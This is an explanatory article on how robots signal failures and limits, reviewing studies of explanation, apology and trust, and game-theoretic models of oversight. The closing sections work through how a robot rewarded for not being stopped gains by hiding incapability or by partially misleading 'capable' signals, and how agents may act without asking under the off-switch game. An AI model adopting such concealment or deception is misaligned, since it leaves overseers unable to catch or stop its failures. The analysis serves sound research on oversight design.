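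A robot that says "I can't pick up the cup" reports only the failed action. If it says "I found the cup, but I can't pick it up because the milk carton is in the way", its partner knows what to move and can rule out a broken camera, because the robot has evidently seen the cup. Listing the completed steps eliminates most of the wrong guesses that people make when a robot gets stuck and says nothing. Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write such explanations, which worked as well as the hand-written ones in an office that was new to the network.

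An explanation can also reveal that the robot is mistaken. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, describe a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the arm can't do something, the software compares the question with what the robot knows about objects, what it currently sees and which actions it can perform. It then reports the mismatch:

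- It doesn't know this kind of object, such as a pineapple.
- It knows the object but can't see one here.
- It has not learned the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It has learned the action, but something has to happen first.

When a robot explains why it can't do a task, the user can correct a mistaken belief behind the explanation. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its belief and tries again. A confidence figure couldn't prompt that correction, because the robot might be quite sure that the drawer is open.

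The categories also help users judge whether trying to help is worthwhile. Users can often correct what the robot believes about the room, or move the wheelchair to give it a better view, but teaching it to cut apples usually takes an expert. However, a user who is wrong about the drawer can replace the robot's correct belief with a false one.

### Admission, apology and repair

After a failure, a robot can admit it, apologise, explain the cause and put things right. Most robots in experiments do several of these together, which makes it hard to tell which of them people are responding to.

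In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding something. Each person saw all three levels of awareness, one after each failure.

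| Awareness | Admits and apologises | Gives the cause | Corrects the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Partial | Yes, but unsure what happened | No | No, asks the partner to |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it misplaced or failed to grasp a piece |

After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot significantly more if it showed partial awareness (a vague admission with an apology) or full awareness (naming the cause and correcting its own mistake) than if it showed none. Full awareness had no significant advantage over partial awareness, but the study could have missed a modest one, since each person saw each level only once.

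The design can't separate the effects of explanation and repair, because the fully aware robot always provided both when there was something to fix. It also can't separate the effect of admitting the failure from that of apologising. Freezing comes closest to a test of words alone, since the robot recovered without anyone having to correct anything. In that case, neither kind of awareness made a significant difference. But people also considered freezing the mildest of the three failures, and one described it as "processing time", so the robot had less trust to regain.

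Tabatabaei and colleagues cite other experiments that test some of these elements separately. Lane and colleagues found that robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. Nesset and colleagues found that a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

#### What an admission tells the partner

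The tangram study measured trust and perceived intelligence, not how quickly people found the misplaced triangle or whether they fixed it. Participants' comments suggest that the robot's silence caused practical trouble. One person was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and another thought they had misunderstood the puzzle when in fact the robot had put a piece in the wrong place. If the robot had admitted its mistake, it could have spared the second person some doubt.

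The partially aware robot gave the same message after every failure, though, and ended it by asking the partner to make any needed fixes. This is useful when the robot has misplaced a triangle, even if the partner isn't told the cause, because it gives them a reason to check the puzzle. But when the robot has frozen, the message sends the partner looking for a mistake that doesn't exist.

If a robot reliably admitted its mistakes, its silence would also be evidence that it had made none. If it misplaces one piece in ten, admits 80% of these mistakes and never admits to a mistake it hasn't made, only about 2% of the pieces it places in silence are wrong. But a warm apology doesn't show a partner how many mistakes the robot fails to notice, and three failures are too few for the partner to learn this from experience.

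### Goodwill and accurate reliance

If an admission only makes people feel better about the robot, it could lead them to leave the robot alone when they should be watching it. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to compare what people do with what the robot does next. Three experiments recorded behaviour after failures, but none tested a spoken admission.

#### Betting on the robot

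Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people bet money on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, they bet on either the robot or a coin toss, and they lost 2 dollars if the bet failed. The researchers combined each choice with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 (fully confident in choosing the coin) to 5 (fully confident in choosing the robot).

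| What people had just seen | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The gripper stayed closed and pushed the bottle | −3.40 |
| The arm froze | −2.46 |
| The robot put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| The robot put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| The robot put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The differences among the failures narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. If they are real, people penalise a robot more for clumsiness than for smoothly doing the wrong thing. Of those who saw the thermos go into the bin, 42% considered the task a success, even though the plastic bottle was still on the table. An admission would be most valuable after this kind of failure, since the partner may not otherwise notice the mistake, but the robot is also least likely to make one because it may not have noticed either.

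People regained confidence in the robot without any apology. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people's bets were indistinguishable from those of people who had seen only a success. After two further successful videos, 95% of all participants preferred the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. A study of apologies therefore needs to include a robot that says nothing and continues the task. Otherwise, researchers may credit the apology with a recovery in confidence that would have happened anyway.

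A simple estimate can show whether people were too forgiving. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, a robot with s successes in n attempts has an estimated chance of success of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After one failure, the robot's estimated chance of success is 1/3, so the coin is the better bet. Two successes then raise the estimate to 3/5, which makes the robot the better bet. People were right to switch back, but a 40% chance of failure is still far above the 20% at which the partner in the earlier example should step in. The robot would need eight successes in a row after the failure to bring its estimated chance of failure below 20%. A partner can therefore have good reason to bet on a robot well before it is safe to stop watching it.

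#### Helping after an alarming failure

Bets show what people expect of a robot, but the viewers could not help it. Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, left 64 people alone with a Baxter robot that was packing groceries. At one point, it couldn't pick up a box of cereal unless the person put the box in or under its gripper. Half of the participants had seen no failures before this, while the other half had seen two alarming ones. In one, the robot threw a foam potato past them or waved its arm wildly near them. In the other, it crushed a bag of crisps or knocked the shopping bag off the table.

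Twenty-six of the 32 people in the first group (81%) helped with the cereal, compared with 19 of the 32 in the second (59%). The difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. The second group had also been with the robot for longer, so boredom may have contributed. Of the 64 participants, 31 didn't believe the failures were accidents, which could have made them less inclined to help.

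The two groups behaved differently but gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had been willing to help. This is a reason for caution about the higher willingness ratings that robots with attempt motions received.

For half of the participants, the robot's screen showed a face that changed from happy to surprised to sad as the robot struggled with the cereal box. Of these 32 people, 24 helped the robot, compared with 21 of the 32 who saw a blank screen, but the difference was not significant. Some people thought the face the robot made during its violent movements meant it was angry with them. When asked how the robot should signal a problem, 29 of the 64 participants suggested sound or speech, about twice as many as suggested facial expressions.

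Keeping away from the robot may have been reasonable. One participant was "ready to dodge any more projectiles", and for someone in that position, reaching under the gripper is much riskier than it was a few minutes earlier. An apology for dropping the cereal wouldn't reduce that risk, but switching off the arm's motors and saying so might. If a robot wins back people's help with a few kind words while its arm is still dangerous, they will rely on it more than they should.

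#### Errors by an expressive robot

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested whether people forgive a likeable robot more easily. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded when talking with half of them, but said the same things to the others without moving. Each man had two conversations without errors, then one in which Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its suggestions with illogical arguments.

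The errors lowered people's trust in both versions, and the robot's influence on their decisions fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. They are more cautious in their account for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), which says that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The clearest difference was that people who lost more trust in the expressive robot also took less of its advice, whereas trust and behaviour were only loosely linked with the motionless robot.

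All the participants were young men, and the errors were bad manners and bad reasoning rather than physical mistakes such as dropping a cup. People may react differently to a robot arm that hesitates expressively before it drops something, especially if the hesitation helps them prepare.

It is also unclear whether the loss of influence was bad. The robot was giving illogical reasons, so people who stopped listening to it were arguably relying on it more accurately than before. One task, ranking paintings by personal preference, has no right answer, so the researchers couldn't score whether the robot's advice helped. Ayaz and colleagues next want to examine whether a robot can repair trust by acknowledging an error or apologising. An apology that restores trust would make people's decisions worse if the robot's next suggestion is just as illogical.

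## Showing limits in advance, and reasons to hide them

A robot apologizes after it has failed, and it starts an attempt motion only once its arm is stuck. Partners who know the robot's limits before the work begins can give it the jobs it can finish and do the others themselves. Researchers have tested several ways of teaching people those limits in advance, or at least early on, while mistakes still do little harm.

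### Demonstrating where an arm can reach

In *Show Me What You Can Do*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2022) developed a method that plans a few arm movements to show a viewer which parts of a table a robot arm can reach. The method keeps a running estimate of b(x), the probability the viewer gives to the arm reaching point x on the table. The true value, f(x), is 1 if the arm can reach x and 0 if it can't.

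The viewer starts with the same b(x) for every point x. After each movement, the method multiplies b(x) by e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from x to the nearest point on the gripper's path, and rescales the results. Points close to the path then look more reachable than distant ones, and a larger γ makes this effect fade faster with distance.

The next movement has to end at a chosen target without collisions. The method picks the movement ξ that minimises

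α Σ e^(β(b(x_i) − f(x_i))) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ_{i+1} − ξ_i‖²,

where x_i is the gripper's position at step i. The second sum keeps the movement short and smooth, as it does for attempt motions. The first makes it cheap to visit places that the viewer wrongly thinks are out of reach. With β = 5, passing through a point that the viewer gives a 20% chance costs 0.02α, compared with 0.61α for a point the viewer gives 90%. The arm therefore takes detours through places it hasn't shown yet. To choose the starting postures and targets, the method simulates the possible combinations and keeps the set of movements that leaves the viewer's map with the smallest total error.

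The gripper can only visit points it can reach, so f is 1 everywhere on its path. The movements show only what the arm can do, so the viewer has to infer its limits from the places it never visits. After four movements, the arm might be unable to reach an unvisited corner, or it might be able to but not have gone there yet.

In the user study, 202 online participants each worked with three simulated arms. After four demonstrations, they marked the points they thought the arm could reach. Their score was the number of points they marked correctly, divided by the number of points that were marked, reachable or both. If an arm can reach 12 points and someone marks 12, eight of them correctly, the score is 8/16, or 50%. People who saw the planned movements scored 65% higher on average than those who saw efficient movements chosen without regard to what the viewer had learned, and 32% higher than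 those who saw the gripper travel from point to point across its reachable area.

Participants then took turns with the same arm to clear four objects from a table, with the participant choosing first. The arm couldn't reach two of the objects, so the team finished fastest only if the person took both. People did better after the planned movements than after the efficient ones, but not significantly better than after the point-to-point tour. The accuracy of their maps correlated only weakly with their reward (0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation). The task is a crude test, though, because people only need to know which of four points the arm can reach, and someone choosing at random would take the right two objects a quarter of the time.

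People were poor judges of what they had learned. Their ratings of how easy it was to tell where the arm could reach correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well they could tell. The point-to-point tour got lower ratings than the efficient movements, even though it left people with better maps.

### Failing early on purpose

A robot can also teach its limits during the work by deliberately choosing an action that will fail. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with a task in which a person put cups in a blue bin while a robot picked up two bottles. The person didn't know about two of the robot's limits. The robot could not locate a green bin, so it could push the blue bin off the table when it reached for the near bottle. It also could not lift the far bottle until someone emptied the water out.

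The robot plans with a table of how many objects end up in the bins for each pair of actions. If it stays idle, the person clears two cups. Going for the near bottle clears one object if the person leaves the bins where they are, and three if they move one. Going for both bottles clears nothing at first, but four objects once the person also empties the far bottle. The robot assumes that a person who sees an action fail has a 90% chance of learning how to respond to that action. The expected numbers of objects over three rounds are then:

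| Robot's action in every round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Pick up the near bottle | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |

Going for both bottles is best, even though the first round fails completely. With only two rounds, the order reverses and the totals are 4, 3.8 and 3.6. A deliberate failure is therefore worthwhile only if the partner will have enough chances to use what they learned from it.

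In the experiment, 60 participants worked with either a robot that planned in this way or one that assumed people would learn all its limits from any single failure. The second robot went for the near bottle first and then for both. But six of the ten people in one group who had seen only the first action did not empty the far bottle in the next round. Teams with the first robot cleared 42% more objects when the robot had to infer from people's behaviour whether they had learned, and 52% more when an experimenter asked them and told the robot.

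The experimenter also told participants that the motors had exceeded their torque limits and explained how torque depends on distance and force. A robot that knows it can't lift a full bottle could ask the person to empty it and move the bin before the first round. If the person agreed, the team would clear 12 objects in three rounds, compared with an expected 7.56 when the robot fails on purpose. Nikolaidis and colleagues did not test such a request. Failing on purpose makes more sense for a robot that can't describe its limit in words, but only if the failure is harmless.

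### Showing the situations that matter most

A self-driving car meets far too many situations to demonstrate them all. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, select the situations in which the robot's choice matters most, which they call critical states. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that the robot expects if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. The situation is critical if

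max_a Q(s, a) − mean_a Q(s, a) > t,

which means that the best action is better than a random one by more than a threshold t. If the car in front brakes hard, braking might be worth 10 and three other actions −20 each. The average is −12.5, so the gap is 22.5. On an empty road, the four actions might be worth 10, 9, 9 and 8, a gap of 1. With t = 5, only the first situation is critical.

The robot learns the values of Q in training, so its list of critical states reflects what it has learned to treat as important, including its mistakes. The robot might take the wrong action in a critical state, or the list might omit a plainly dangerous situation. If the list includes pedestrians on zebra crossings but none crossing elsewhere, a passenger should be ready to brake for people who cross elsewhere.

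People find it hard to notice what is missing. In one online experiment, 72 people judged a program that played Pong, a video game in which a paddle hits a ball. Their trust fell sharply when they saw the program take a wrong action in a critical state, but not significantly when a type of critical state was missing. Almost half of those who had seen the program act correctly in critical states still said they would take control in similar ones.

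In the main experiment, 60 people compared two driving programs, one of which had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw either ten critical states for each program, a selection of random situations, or a minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in each of nine situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program.

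They were also less likely than the others to take control from either program in the situations that mattered. With the worse program, leaving it in control is better only when it could have handled the situation. Participants answered questions about pictures, so the experiment shows that they could tell the programs apart, but not that they would have taken the wheel in time.

### When a robot gains by being open

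The methods so far assume that the robot aims to inform its partner. Whether it gains by doing so depends on what its designers reward.

Suppose that letting a robot continue is worth +10 if it can do the task and −30 if it cannot, and that stopping it is worth 0. The robot knows whether it is capable, but its partner knows only that there is an 80% chance that it is. A partner who is told nothing expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 from letting the robot continue, and so lets it. With an honest cue, the partner stops the robot whenever it is incapable and expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. An imperfect cue that catches 60% of the incapable cases and gives false alarms in 15% of the capable ones still raises the partner's expected value from 2 to 4.4.

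A robot that shares the partner's payoff therefore does better by giving the cue, while one that is rewarded only when nobody stops it does better by staying silent, because an honest cue would lead the partner to stop it one time in five. Designers could create this incentive for silence by accident, for example by counting every takeover as a failure during training. Rewarding a robot for its partner's trust is no safer, because warnings that predict nothing can still increase people's trust in a robot.

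Staying silent helps such a robot only if the partner would let it continue by default. With these payoffs, the partner would do so only if the chance that the robot can do the task is above 75%.

| Chance that the robot is capable | Cue | Partner's expected payoff | How often the robot continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 2 | Always |
| 80% | Honest | 8 | 80% of the time |
| 70% | None | 0 | Never |
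| 70% | Honest | 7 | 70% of the time |

If it is capable in 70% of cases, even a robot whose only goal is to continue does better with an honest cue than with silence. But it could do better still by signalling "capable" in every capable case and in just under 78% of the incapable ones. The signal would then be right slightly more than 75% of the time, so a partner who knew this would still let the robot continue when it gave that signal. The robot would continue about 93% of the time, and the partner would gain almost nothing compared with always stopping it.

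A robot may also stay silent about a problem even when it shares its partner's payoff. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf is about to collapse, which its operator can't see. Fetching an item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so they expect fetching the item to be worth 49 on average. Asking for oversight lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator does not take the request as evidence of danger, they still expect 49 and let the robot go ahead. Asking would then lower the payoff without preventing the collapse, so the robot stays silent and the shelf comes down. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, the operator stops it. A history of false alarms could also lead the operator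 to discount the robot's requests, which would again give it a reason to stay silent.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to press the off switch. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot has only an estimate. If the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30, acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the person stops the action when it would do harm. A robot designed to serve the person's interests therefore has no reason to disable the switch, as long as the person chooses well. In this example, if the person chose wrongly more than 43% of the time, the robot would do better to act at once.

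In this game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is old or new. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

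| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average can rise to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So under the best strategy, the assistant acts without asking the person half the time, even though both want the same thing. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and get an average of 2.

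#### Why a little communication can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that a robot able to tell its partner a little more can leave fewer decisions to them. In the following example, adapted from theirs, a robot knows which of three loads it is carrying, and its partner knows which of four shelves the load has to go on. All 12 combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff for going ahead, and stopping is worth 0.

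| | Load A | Load B | Load C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Shelf 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Shelf 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Shelf 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- **No signal.** The robot should always ask. The partner can't tell the loads apart and approves only shelf 4, for an average of 2.5.
- **A lamp that is on or off.** The robot should ask about loads A and B, using the lamp to show which it has, and put load C on the shelf without asking. The average is 3.29, slightly more than the 3.25 they could get if the robot always asked.
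- **A lamp with three colours.** The robot can identify every load, so it should always ask again. The average is 3.46.

The on-off lamp can separate only two cases, and the robot uses it where mistakes carry the largest penalties. The robot has no signal left for load C, where the penalty for a mistake is only 1, so it acts alone. (In Garber and colleagues' own version, the value corresponding to 1.5 here is 1, and with the lamp, always asking then does equally well.) Many cues that robots use are about as limited as the lamp, such as a tone that is either steady or falling.

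The result depends on the strong assumptions that the robot and the person have exactly the same payoff, know the rules of the game and follow the best possible pair of strategies. It also assumes that the person is rational, that asking does not reduce the payoff, and that they play only once. Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but leave open how often they arise in practice.

*The Oversight Game* (2025), a later paper on when people should oversee AI agents, summarises the finding as showing that private information leads even aligned agents to resist shutdown. In the model, the person gets a higher average payoff when the robot acts alone on load C, so "resist" may suggest a conflict that isn't there. But if the payoff leaves out something the person cares about, they would have no chance to object.

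### Tests with people

The two off-switch papers and Tong's model are theoretical and include no experiments with people. None of the robot studies described so far trained a robot to avoid being stopped and then tested it with human partners.

The nearest evidence comes from *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people in a driving simulator encountered an automated car trying to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three control programs. One program made it easy to predict that the car would give way, another kept drivers unsure of what it would do, and a third switched between the two. Drivers took advantage of the predictable car by increasingly refusing to let it in, but yielded to the unpredictable one. They also trusted the unpredictable car least, giving it a median rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable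 car and 3 for the one that switched.

A robot can therefore benefit from being hard for real people to read. But the designers wrote this incentive into the car's planning software, so the car did not learn it in training. The car also hid whether it would give way, not whether it could merge, and the drivers could block it but not switch it off. Their low trust suggests that they noticed its erratic behaviour. A robot that hides a limit may be harder to catch, because it can move normally until it fails.
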